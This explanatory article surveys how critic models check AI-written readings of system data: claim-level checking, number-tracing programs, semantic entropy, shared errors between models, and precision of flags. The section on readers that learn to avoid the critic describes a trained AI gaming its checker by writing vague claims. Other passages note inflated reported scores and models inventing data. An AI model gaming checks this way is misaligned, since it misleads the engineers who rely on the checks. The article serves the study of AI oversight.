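The critic should receive a full record of what the reader did, but not the reader's argument for its conclusions. The scores for the new and old sessions are only weak evidence for hiding the reader's reasoning, since they differed by 1.5 points and the new session also hid the original request. Song also mentions an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them. The critic still needs the record of the reader's actions because such records can expose errors. In Owen and Bye's test of AI agents, the record of repeated training runs showed that the reported scores were inflated.

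Checking all claims in one call is cheaper than making a call for each. In Goel, Schwartz and Qi's *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), a judge model compared each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same question. Judging all the sentences together roughly halved the cost of detection. It also raised the share of faulty sentences caught from 53% to 72%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 46% to 37%. A judge that assessed each answer as a whole caught 32% of the faulty answers, compared with 53% for the judge that worked sentence by sentence. These experiments used 2025 models to compare answers with other answers, so the figures could be quite different for a current critic that checks claims against a table.

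A critic's verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), repeating a set of claim checks changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts but moved the overall rates by at most four points. One run may therefore be enough to compare two readers, but not to decide whether to undo a deployment.

The instructions above require evidence before a verdict because a language model writes its output in order. If it writes "supported" first, the quotation that follows can't affect the verdict, and the model may pick a quotation to fit it. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses a similar order, in which the auditing model gives a brief reason, the label of a piece of evidence and then a verdict, with "unknown" for missing evidence. The paper does not test whether this order helps. The order may matter less for models that reason at length before they answer.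 The quotation is still useful for those models, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted entry exists.

### Five kinds of checker

A prompted model is only one way to check a reading. The main alternatives compare different things, and so they miss different faults.

| Kind of checker | What it compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | A claim with the data | Can handle any claim and explain its verdict | Verdicts can change between runs |
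| Small trained classifier | A claim with a passage | Fast and cheap | Less reliable on difficult claims |
| Program | A number or structured statement with records | Exact and repeatable | Can check only the forms it was written for |
| Observer with a probe | A sentence with the text before it | Needs one pass and no written answer | Gives a score without evidence |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers with each other | Needs no separate reference | Never consults the data |

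In *Making Sense of Sensors*, Rico and Larson (2026) prompted three language models to score AI readings of simulated water-use data from household tanks, checking for hallucinations and contradictions with the data. The readings scored better when the AI reader also received statistical summaries and information about the sensors and the household's water use.

A small "natural language inference" classifier decides whether one text implies another. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* uses one to save money. If the classifier is more than 99% confident that a passage supports a claim, the claim is accepted as supported. Otherwise, a large model decides. This is safe only if the classifier's confidence is reliable. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 extracted claims against the sentences they came from. A prompted GPT-4o disagreed with their labels in 5 cases, while a classifier disagreed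 in 32 or 12, depending on its configuration.

Programs are cheaper still. For checking citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) puts the cost of rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per entry and that of language models at about a hundred times as much. But a program can check only claims in a form its developers anticipated. It could compare "3.1%" with the table, but a person or a model would have to interpret "the service came under strain".

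An observer is a model that reads the source and the claim but doesn't write a verdict. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, give a separate model a passage followed by a sentence and record its activations at the final full stop. A small classifier called a linear probe turns them into a probability that the passage does not support the sentence:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

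Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and constant learned in training. The probe reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries. It reached 0.75 on stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, and a larger observer reached 0.84 on those stories.

The news result probably overstates how well this would work in practice. A language model wrote the false sentences on request, and the probe may have learned that model's writing habits. The probe also gave its lowest scores on general text to repetitive passages. When O'Neill and colleagues pushed a model's activations in the "supported" direction while it wrote summaries, 84% of the summaries became repetitive. The signal may therefore partly measure whether a sentence repeats what came before. If so, the probe could flag a correct calculation, such as "the error rate rose more than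 fifteenfold", as unsupported because those words aren't in the table.

### Why agreement is not evidence

Agreement methods ask a model the same question several times and treat unstable answers as suspect. In the method behind *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "France's capital, Paris" count as one answer. The spread of the groups gives the semantic entropy:

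H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. According to Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, this separates right from wrong answers about 10% more accurately than methods such as asking a model to double-check its own work.

Suppose an engineer asks the reader ten times when the last deployment took place. Five answers give 11:40, three give 11:15 and two report no record of a deployment. The entropy is about 1.03, and the engineer has good reason to distrust 11:40. If all ten answers give 11:40 instead, the entropy is zero, the best possible score, even though the table contains no deployments. The data can affect this score only through the reader's answers, so it has no effect if the reader ignores it.

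A confabulation can easily be this stable. Out of ten readings of rising memory use and errors, all ten might mention a leak, because a leak is the usual explanation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling can reinforce this kind of error. They try to reduce the problem by collecting answers from several models instead of one, but this raised their F1 for whole answers only a little, from 62.0% to 65.1%. Models that have learned from similar incident reports are likely to guess the same cause.

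Each run of the critic checks the reading's claims against the table again, which repeating the reader does not do. The critic's runs can still share a mistake.

### Tracing numbers to their source

Most unsupported numbers in AI agents' papers came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks whether a number's label in the agent's files matches its description in the paper. The program uses no language model.

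It first finds every entry that rounds to the number in the paper. It then compares C, the set of words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words that label the entry, including its file name:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words a claim shares with a label, and the denominator penalises long labels, which would otherwise match almost anything. One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match, with a score of 0.38, was an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" whose value was 0.87487. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the program's threshold of 0.12. Human annotators agreed that the first number was traceable and that the second came from the wrong source.

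A high score can still be a coincidence, especially in a file full of similar results. The program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749 itself. The program certifies the number only if its score reaches the threshold and is higher than every decoy's score.

Across all the numbers that people labelled, the program certified 85, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 were traceable. Recall on those papers, meaning the share of traceable numbers that the program certified, was only 34%. Its coverage, the share of all reported results that it certified, was 23%. (Precision and recall here describe the numbers a checker accepts. For a critic that flags faults, they usually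 describe the flags.)

The table below compares the program with other methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable. The "Embeddings" method replaces shared words with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
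| Embeddings, no decoys | 21 | 20 | 95% | 21% |
| Embeddings with decoys | 54 | 40 | 74% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| The program | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| The program and Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The program's recall is higher here than 34% because the labelled sample deliberately included extra certified numbers.

Opus 5.5 made more of the errors that matter than the program did, even though it looks like the clear winner. It accepted 19 of the 53 labelled numbers without proper support, while the program accepted 7. Opus 5.5 also relied on the program to find the three most likely entries for each number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the program certify what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review. They warn against treating uncertified numbers as false, since 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers in the final test were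 traceable.

How useful the decoys are depends on which errors are likely. Without them, the program would have certified 103 numbers, 95 of them traceable, which is the same precision with better recall. But it would also have certified 18.9% of a separate set of deliberately false values, compared with 1.3% when it used the decoys. Only six of the labelled numbers were missing from the files, so the sample could show little of the decoys' benefit. They would matter more for a reader that often invents numbers.

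The program also exposed a weakness in the benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers and 63% in Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge may have checked just the headline results, because it had only about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers. That possibility is a good reason to make a critic list every claim before it judges any.

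The method would need changes for system data. It ignores tables with more than 200 rows, on the assumption that a reported result rarely comes straight from bulk data, so it would skip a day of measurements taken every minute, which has 1,440 rows. Engineers could first compute labelled summaries, such as the highest error rate in each hour. Even then, the program would check only the "3.1%" in the web-service reading, because it skips numbers with a single significant digit, like 0.2%, and doesn't count a time like 11:40 as a number.

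### Looking for evidence against a claim

A claim can have support in the data and still be too strong. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing" and measures it in research reports that AI systems wrote from many documents.

The method first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with all their hedges. For each conclusion, a model then goes through every document the report cites twice, once to collect findings that support the conclusion and once to collect whatever a sceptical reader would weigh against it. The model sorts the second set by type. Some findings go against the conclusion, some confirm a limit already stated in it, and some show a rival approach succeeding. Only the first type counts directly against a claim, so careful claims aren't penalised for stating their limits. For one claim,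 that a form of reinforcement learning would become a mainstream way to train reasoning models, the two passes returned 61 supporting and 77 countervailing findings.

The method then groups the findings by topic, and GPT-5 scores the conclusion by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to them. A score of 1 means no repair, and 2 means adding a caveat. A 3 means changing something important, such as scope or certainty. A 4 means substituting a much narrower or mixed conclusion, and a 5 means substituting a different one. For example, one report included the claim that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The documents showed that the technique reduced both problems without eliminating either, so the claim scored 5.

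Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the four sets.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
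| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The order of the systems is more trustworthy than the percentages. Two of the authors scored 73 claims themselves. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and GPT-5 matched the first author 56% of the time. But the first author gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher. Other judge models were harsher still, though they ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order. The first author also gave Luna the best score of the three, so that result doesn't depend only on OpenAI's own model.

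A sceptical pass, which searches for evidence against a claim, would be useful for system data because a critic that looks only for support can stop too early. Suppose memory use had also reached 6.6 GB at 03:00, during a nightly backup, while the error rate stayed at 0.2%. A critic that searched only for evidence that high memory use caused the afternoon's errors would find the afternoon rows and could miss the 03:00 row, which shows that the service had coped with the same memory use twelve hours earlier.

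The collected evidence can also improve a report. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports with it, their scores on a separate expert rubric rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, respectively. Revising without new material added only 0.4 and 1.1 points.

Part of the problem was that the systems opened few of the documents they cited, 19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5. Singha Roy and colleagues gave them the full documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. A reader given only an extract of a log has a similar problem, because the rest of the log may contain lines that would qualify its conclusion.

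## Why critics miss confabulation and flag sound claims

A critic that follows all of these steps will still sometimes accept a claim that the data do not support, such as the 11:40 deployment, or flag one that they do support. Its *recall* is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of supported claims it flags. A test has to report both, because a critic that flagged every claim would have perfect recall but be useless.

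False alarms were the bigger problem when Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* Each model received 624 pairs of a claim and the web page cited for it. The claims came from one long report on 25 topics, from penguins to cryptocurrency regulation. The researchers had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. In one altered claim, the Taylor series became a finite sum, though the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Six models proposed the answer labels, and a human reviewer checked every label.

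The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the cruder ones, such as negations. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the page supported. The models at the two ends of that range still had similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65. The recall figures below are calculated from those scores and the published rejection rates.

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate |
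|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | About 86% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | About 98% | 47% |

Only 18% of the pairs were supported, so the false-alarm rates are based on about 115 claims from a single report. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also no longer the best available. Still, the result is evidence against the common worry that critics are too lenient.

### Judging plausibility instead of the data

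A critic model has learned from the same kinds of incident reports as the model it checks. To decide whether the metrics support a claim of a memory leak, it can examine the metrics or rely on how plausible a leak sounds. Relying on plausibility often gives the right answer, because plausible claims are more often supported than implausible ones. But it fails on confabulations, which are by definition plausible even though the data doesn't support them.

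Researchers detect this shortcut with a *claim-only baseline*. They give the model the claims without the evidence and count how many verdicts it still gets right. Models have beaten chance this way on fact-checking and natural language inference datasets, often because the wording of a claim hints at the correct verdict. For instance, people asked to write false claims tend to add words like "not" or "never", and a model can learn to treat those words as signs of falsehood. A high score on such a dataset therefore doesn't reliably show that the model compares claims with evidence.

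In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect errors without evidence to check against. They took answers to science questions from the Reddit forum r/AskScience and had a model alter a fact in each one. In an answer about ageing, for example, it replaced DNA with RNA as the molecule that cells copy. Human annotators discarded more than 40% of the alterations because they were implausible, true or badly marked, which left 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers. The critic then saw a question with one answer and decided whether the answer contained an error. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and the best model, Gemma-3-27B, was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

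Some of that success comes from knowing science, which is legitimate in this test. But a critic of system data that was right 70% of the time might be relying only on background knowledge, and we could not tell from its score whether it had read the table.

Wang and colleagues also showed models the original and altered answers side by side and asked which one contained the error. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.53, even though this task should be easier because the answers differ only where one was altered. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on whether an answer sounds coherent, and both answers sounded coherent here. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 67% to 60%, and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

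Stronger evidence comes from a task in which models had to mark the altered words. Wang and colleagues analysed 5,826 wrong marks by Gemma and Llama models and found that 61% were unrelated to the error. The models often marked a prominent name or technical term instead. A critic like this could correctly report that a reading contains an error but point an engineer to the wrong sentence. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better.

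Supplying the evidence does not fully solve the problem. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) cites studies in which evidence failed to override a model's prior beliefs, and in which judges made errors when the reference conflicted with their knowledge. This matters for system data because the faults that most need explaining are often unusual.

The best remedy is to test the critic on claims whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are supported. A developer can pair each claim with two tables, one that supports it and one that does not. For example, "The error rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1%" could be paired with a table from the day of the incident and one from a quiet day. A critic that ignores the table will return the same verdict both times, so it will score exactly 50%. The developer can also run the critic with no table, in which case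 it should answer "not in the data" for every claim about the service. If it marks the memory leak as supported, it is judging by plausibility.

### Errors that reader and critic share

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, found that models agree surprisingly often even about things that do not exist. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and then answer one another's questions. One model wrote a question about which two particles take part in the fictional "Peterson interaction" and chose "neutrino and neutron" as the correct answer.

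Each question had four options, so random guessing would match the question writer's choice 25% of the time. The other models matched it 54% of the time. In another version, the question writer wrote a paragraph about its invented concept and based the question on that. The other models matched its choice 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph.

Clues in the questions explain part of this. For most of the models, the correct option was the longest in more than half of the paragraph-based questions. People could have used the same clue, but when Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves, they got only 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the paragraph-based ones right. The models evidently had something else in common, which a confabulating reader and its critic may also share.

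The extra detail also made the inventions harder to recognise. Claude 3 Opus answered 87% of the paragraph-based questions but only 44% of the direct ones. It usually refused the rest of the direct questions, often because the concept seemed fictional. (The agreement figures exclude refusals.) Models recognised inventions more reliably when Zhou and colleagues asked them whether the concept was fictional. A critic should therefore check whether the data record a deployment before assessing what the deployment did.

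Models share errors on ordinary questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even across companies. A better critic will make fewer errors, but its remaining errors are more likely to match those of a good reader.

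This also helps explain *self-preference*, the tendency of a model to overrate its own work or that of related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than that model scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for models from the same company. Models more accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too low. A judge might also prefer prose that resembles its own, but these were multiple-choice answers, so shared mistakes were enough to produce the effect.

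Newer and quite different judges have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster judges called "decision models". Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The two kinds of judge also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human labels.

The most promising remedy is to add a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as a calculation in code or a search of the deployment log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results support this, since their number-tracing program and Claude Opus 5.5 had higher precision together than either had alone. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it will judge, using questions with known answers.

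### Paraphrases and inferences that look like inventions

A useful reading restates the data in other words, and a critic that looks for matching words will treat the restatement as new information. *LLM-as-Judge for Hallucination Detection* describes a very small test of this, in which a critic checked nine analyses against excerpts from Apple's annual filings. The critic counted supported and unsupported claims, and was supposed to reject any analysis with more than 30% unsupported.

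Three of the analyses were meant to contain only claims from the filings. Llama 3.3 70B rejected one of them after flagging 4 of its 11 claims as unsupported, apparently because they were paraphrases. It accepted the other two but flagged some of their claims as well, bringing the total to 9 of 31 claims, or 29%. A model wrote these analyses, so some of the flags may have been correct.

In Leung and colleagues' larger test, critics also rejected many supported claims. They were instructed to check whether the specific facts were "present" on the web page, which may encourage a literal search. The critics in Zhang's experiments accepted 94% to 100% of supported answers, but those answers were exact copies of the reference. Rewording probably explains part of the difference, though the web pages were also much longer than Zhang's references.

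A claim can also be more general or more specific than the data. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), an automatic checker tested the premises of models' arguments with questions about a source document. It flagged too many premises as ungrounded, because some questions were too generic and some premises didn't match the document's level of detail. People who rechecked the flags restored the sound premises. A critic could wrongly flag "Errors peaked in mid-afternoon" for the same reason, since no single row of the table shows a peak.

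A critic's instructions strongly affect how often it flags additions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards for judging the claims in an answer against a reference.

- *Faithfulness*: flag the answer if, for some c, R does not establish c.
- *Factual correctness*: flag the answer if, for some c, R contradicts c, or c is a specific claim that is false.

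Faithfulness and factual correctness both rule out answers that contradict the reference or add a false detail, but only faithfulness rules out a true detail that the reference doesn't contain. Valjakka and colleagues hand-labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. Critics instructed to judge faithfulness flagged many true additions. Instructing them to judge factual correctness instead reduced these flags and improved agreement with the human labels for most combinations of critic and answering model. The size of the effect differed between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not depend only on how capable the critic is.

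Copying the looser instruction for system data would be a mistake, because the critic would then accept the claim about the 11:40 deployment whenever it happened to be true. A better remedy is to keep the strict standard and give the critic examples of supported rewording, rounding, calculation and inference. The critic can then recheck every flagged claim by naming the exact words that go beyond the data. If it can't find any, it should withdraw the flag.

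### Long and numerical data

A critic can also go wrong by looking at only part of the data. The best evidence comes from AI readers, which face the same difficulty. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had agents based on five models diagnose 335 web service failures from 68.5 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces, which came to more than 523 million lines. Claude Opus 4.5 then looked for reasoning faults in all 1,675 runs, and the researchers verified each classification.

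| Fault | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gave the data a meaning that the values did not have | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% |
| Mistook a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Relied on only one type of data | 26.9% |

These figures count runs with at least one fault, so they do not mean that 71% of claims were unsupported. All five models are from 2025, and current ones may do much better. But the rate of invented meanings was similar for all five, from 67% to 80%, so Kim, Park and colleagues blamed the agents' shared design more than any particular model.

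More careful instructions did not solve the problem. One experiment warned Claude Sonnet 4 about the most frequent faults. It mentioned the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Another required it to state a hypothesis for each type of measurement. It examined more of the data but misread the data about as often. Telling a critic to "read all the data carefully" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

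Changing the design worked better. Each agent consisted of two models: one wrote code to query the data, and the other drew conclusions from a prose summary of the results. Giving the second model the code and its full output as well reduced communication failures between the two by up to 15 percentage points. A critic should likewise receive the rows and the output of any calculation, not just a summary.

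Doing the numerical work before a model sees the data also helps. In experiments by Riddell and colleagues, the models received alerts instead of raw measurements, and arithmetic errors were rare in all conditions.

The test on Apple's filings shows why a program should apply the final rule as well. A critic should give a verdict on each claim and leave the counting to code. The rule in this test was to reject an analysis if more than 30% of its claims were unsupported. In three of the nine analyses, 3 of the 10 claims contained a number that was wrong by 5% to 15%. The 70B critic rejected all three analyses, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B accepted them. The smaller model's counts suggest that it noticed most of the wrong numbers, although the developer concluded that it had missed them. It counted three unsupported claims out of ten in two of the analyses and two out of ten in the third,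 so it applied the rule correctly all three times. The larger model also counted three out of ten in two of the analyses, but it rejected both. In another analysis, the smaller model counted 5 unsupported claims out of 12, or 42%, and accepted it anyway.

### Readers that learn to avoid the critic

A developer can train the reader by rewarding it when the critic finds no fault. The reader then learns to produce claims the critic accepts, which may not be accurate. If the critic is lenient about some kind of false claim, the reader can learn to make more claims of that kind. Leung and colleagues argue that the reader may learn to hedge too much or cite too little if the critic is too strict.

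Suppose the reader earns a reward only if the critic flags nothing, and the critic wrongly flags 18% of specific, supported claims. If the errors are independent, a reading with seven such claims passes with probability 0.82⁷, or about 25%. A vague reading such as "Error rates and memory use varied over the day" would pass almost every time. The reader would therefore earn more by being vague, even if all its specific claims were supported.

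Leung and colleagues did not train any models, so this is an argument and not a measurement. They do cite an experiment in which training with a weak judge produced gains that disappeared under stronger judges. There is also some evidence that vague answers can earn good scores. *CloudIR-Bench* notes that engineers often describe an incident as "A due to B", where A is the visible problem and B its cause. The model that misdiagnosed the file-upload incident scored well partly because it got A right. A critic that checks claims one at a time would flag the wrong cause, but the reader could avoid the flag by describing A and leaving B out.

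The critic can discourage this by also checking what a reading omits. Zhang tested this on answers that left out half of the reference. When critics split the answer into claims and checked each one, Opus 4.6 recognised 55.5% of these answers as incomplete, and GPT-4.1 only 16%. When they split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, the figures rose to 95% and 87%. The comparison is a little unfair because the instructions for the first method did not mention completeness.

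For the web service, a critic would first list the main features of the table, including the rise in errors and memory use, and then check that the reading mentions them. It would still need to look for unsupported claims, which a check for omissions does not find. The two checks are probably best done in separate calls, because Opus 4.6 recognised only 80% of the incomplete answers when it did both in one call. It is also sensible to keep one critic out of training, so that the developer can see whether the reader has improved or has only learned to pass the other critic's checks.

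### How often a flag is correct

Suppose a set of readings contains 200 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A critic with 80% recall flags 16 of those 20. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags 18 of the 180 supported claims. So only 16 of its 34 flags are correct, a *precision* of 47%. If 100 of the claims were unsupported, the same critic would flag 80 correctly and 10 wrongly, for a precision of 89%.

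In general, if u is the share of claims that are unsupported, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = ur / (ur + (1 − u)f)

The next table also applies this to the two critics from Leung and colleagues' test. It assumes that the critics would have the same error rates on system data, which nobody has shown.

| Critic | 20 of 200 claims unsupported | 100 of 200 claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
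| Recall 80%, false-alarm rate 10% | 16 correct flags, 18 wrong: 47% | 80 correct flags, 10 wrong: 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 correct flags, 33 wrong: 34% | 86 correct flags, 18 wrong: 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 correct flags, 85 wrong: 19% | 98 correct flags, 47 wrong: 68% |

A critic's precision therefore falls as the reader improves, even if the critic stays the same. An engineer who finds that most flags are wrong may start to ignore them all. When the reader is good, lowering the false-alarm rate can matter more than raising recall. With 20 unsupported claims, halving the first critic's false-alarm rate to 5% would raise its precision from 47% to 64%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 53%.

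The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of unsupported claims. The first critic raises 34 flags when there are 20 unsupported claims, and 90 when there are 100. Someone who has measured the critic's recall and false-alarm rate on claims with known answers can use them to correct the count.

### The case for using critics anyway

Wang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the use of language models to judge scientific facts. But the critics they tested had to judge truth from memory, while a critic of system data can check claims against the data. Checking whether a table contains 3.1% is much easier than knowing whether a statement about cell biology is true or whether an essay is good. Critics also do better in tests where they receive the information they need.

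| Test | What the critic receives | Verdicts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|
| *ReFACT* | A scientific answer, with no source | 67% for GPT-4o |
| *MIRAGE-Bench* | An agent's instructions, history and surroundings | 76–77% |
| Zhang, on common misconceptions | An answer and a short reference | 93–98.5% |

The models and tasks differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of supplying evidence. Zhang's test is also easy, because half of its 400 answers copy the reference and the other half are misconceptions that contradict it.

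*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to confabulation from system data, using the actions of AI agents in situations that invite invention. In one case, a colleague asked an agent which department had organised a meeting, and the agent answered Engineering although it had no information about this. Three models, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 160 such actions as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. They agreed with human labels on 76% to 77% of all the actions and on 79% to 89.5% of the hallucinated ones. When o4-mini judged the same actions again with more randomness in its output, it repeated its verdict only 82% to 85% of the time, so part of its disagreement with people may be noise.

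A critic can also be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to certify a reading. In the example with 20 unsupported claims, an engineer could check just the 34 flagged claims, about a sixth of the 200, and would find 16 of the 20. Only 4 of the 166 unflagged claims would be unsupported, or 2.4%, compared with 10% of all 200.

Disagreement between critics can show which claims most need human attention. The six models that proposed labels for Leung and colleagues disagreed on 115 of the 624 pairs about whether the page supported the claim. On those pairs, individual models matched the reviewer's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time. The reviewer upheld every unanimous verdict, but had seen the verdicts first, and models that share errors can be unanimous and wrong.

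Certifying that a reading has no unsupported claims is much harder. Suppose a reading makes three: that there was a deployment at 11:40, that there was a memory leak, and that the deployment introduced the leak. If a critic with 80% recall made independent errors, it would miss all three only 0.8% of the time. But the claims form one familiar story, and a critic that finds the story plausible may accept all of it. In the worst case, the critic would always catch or miss the three together, and the reading would pass without a flag 20% of the time.

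## What scrambled, swapped, random and missing data each test

An engineer can test whether the reader uses its data by altering the data, asking for a new reading with the same instructions, and comparing the two readings. If the reader writes much the same thing whatever data it receives, its readings carry no information about the service.

Language models vary their wording from one run to the next, so the engineer also needs several readings of the unaltered data. If those readings differ from each other as much as they differ from a reading of scrambled data, the scrambling has had no effect.

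### The dead salmon

The best-known test of this kind is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then searched 8,064 voxels, the small cubes of space from which the scanner records a signal, and found 16 whose signal changed while a photograph was on display, with a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

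Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, which lets through about one in a thousand voxels that contain only noise. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance. Sixteen passed, which is more than expected, but neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to come in clusters. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25.

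According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, some bloggers mistakenly concluded that the fish was still thinking. It would also be wrong to conclude that brain scans are worthless, since the corrected analysis gave the right answer. The study was aimed at the failure to correct for multiple tests. In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant brain-imaging studies in one journal in 2008, of which 67 had not made this correction. The salmon result doesn't show how many of those 67 reported something false. The paper also notes that the correction doesn't fix other errors, such as selecting voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reporting how strong the correlation is.

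A reader with a large table can make the salmon mistake too. If the web service recorded 200 metrics instead of two, some of them would rise in the early afternoon by coincidence. If the reader reported the most striking rise, a critic would accept the claim because the table does show it, even though the reader could find something equally striking on most days.

### What each alteration keeps

The salmon experiment kept the scanner, photographs and analysis but replaced a living brain with a dead one. Each way of altering system data similarly removes some structure and keeps the rest.

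| Alteration | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the hours, keeping each row intact | Order, and so trends and durations | Every value, and which error rate goes with which memory figure |
| Shuffle each column separately | Order, and the link between columns | Each column's values |
| Shuffle the labels | Which series measures what, or which day had the incident | The numbers and their order |
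| Surrogate series | When things happened, and links to other series | The values, and roughly how smoothly they change |
| Swap in another period or system | The link to this case | Everything that makes real data look real |
| Random values matched in distribution | Order, links and exact values | Typical size and spread |
| Pure noise | Everything about the system, including plausible ranges | The layout of the table |
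| No data | The whole table | The instructions, and anything they give away |
| Randomised system, such as a neural network with random weights | Whatever the system learned | Its design and its inputs |

The instructions often give away more than an engineer might expect. A reader told to "explain Tuesday afternoon's outage" can write about rising errors without any table, so a reading with no data shows how much of the text the request alone could produce. (Some models go further and describe data they never received.)

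### Which claims should survive

The four hourly error rates from 12:00 to 15:00 were 0.2%, 0.9%, 2.0% and 3.1%. One shuffle of those hours gives 2.0%, 0.2%, 3.1% and 0.9%, which leaves the average at 1.55% and the maximum at 3.1%. A reader that reports a maximum of 3.1% for both orders is right both times, so the repetition isn't evidence that it ignored the data. But the error rate rose through the afternoon only in the original order, so a reader that reports the same rise for the shuffled data is making a false claim.

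An engineer should therefore write down which claims ought to change before running the test. For the web service, with the whole day's hours shuffled, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Hours shuffled, rows intact | Columns shuffled separately | Quiet day swapped in | No data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest hourly error rate was 3.1% | Should stay | Should stay | Should go | Should go |
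| Memory use was high in the hours with the most errors | Should stay | Should usually go | Should go | Should go |
| The error rate rose from 12:00 to 15:00 | Should usually go | Should usually go | Should go | Should go |
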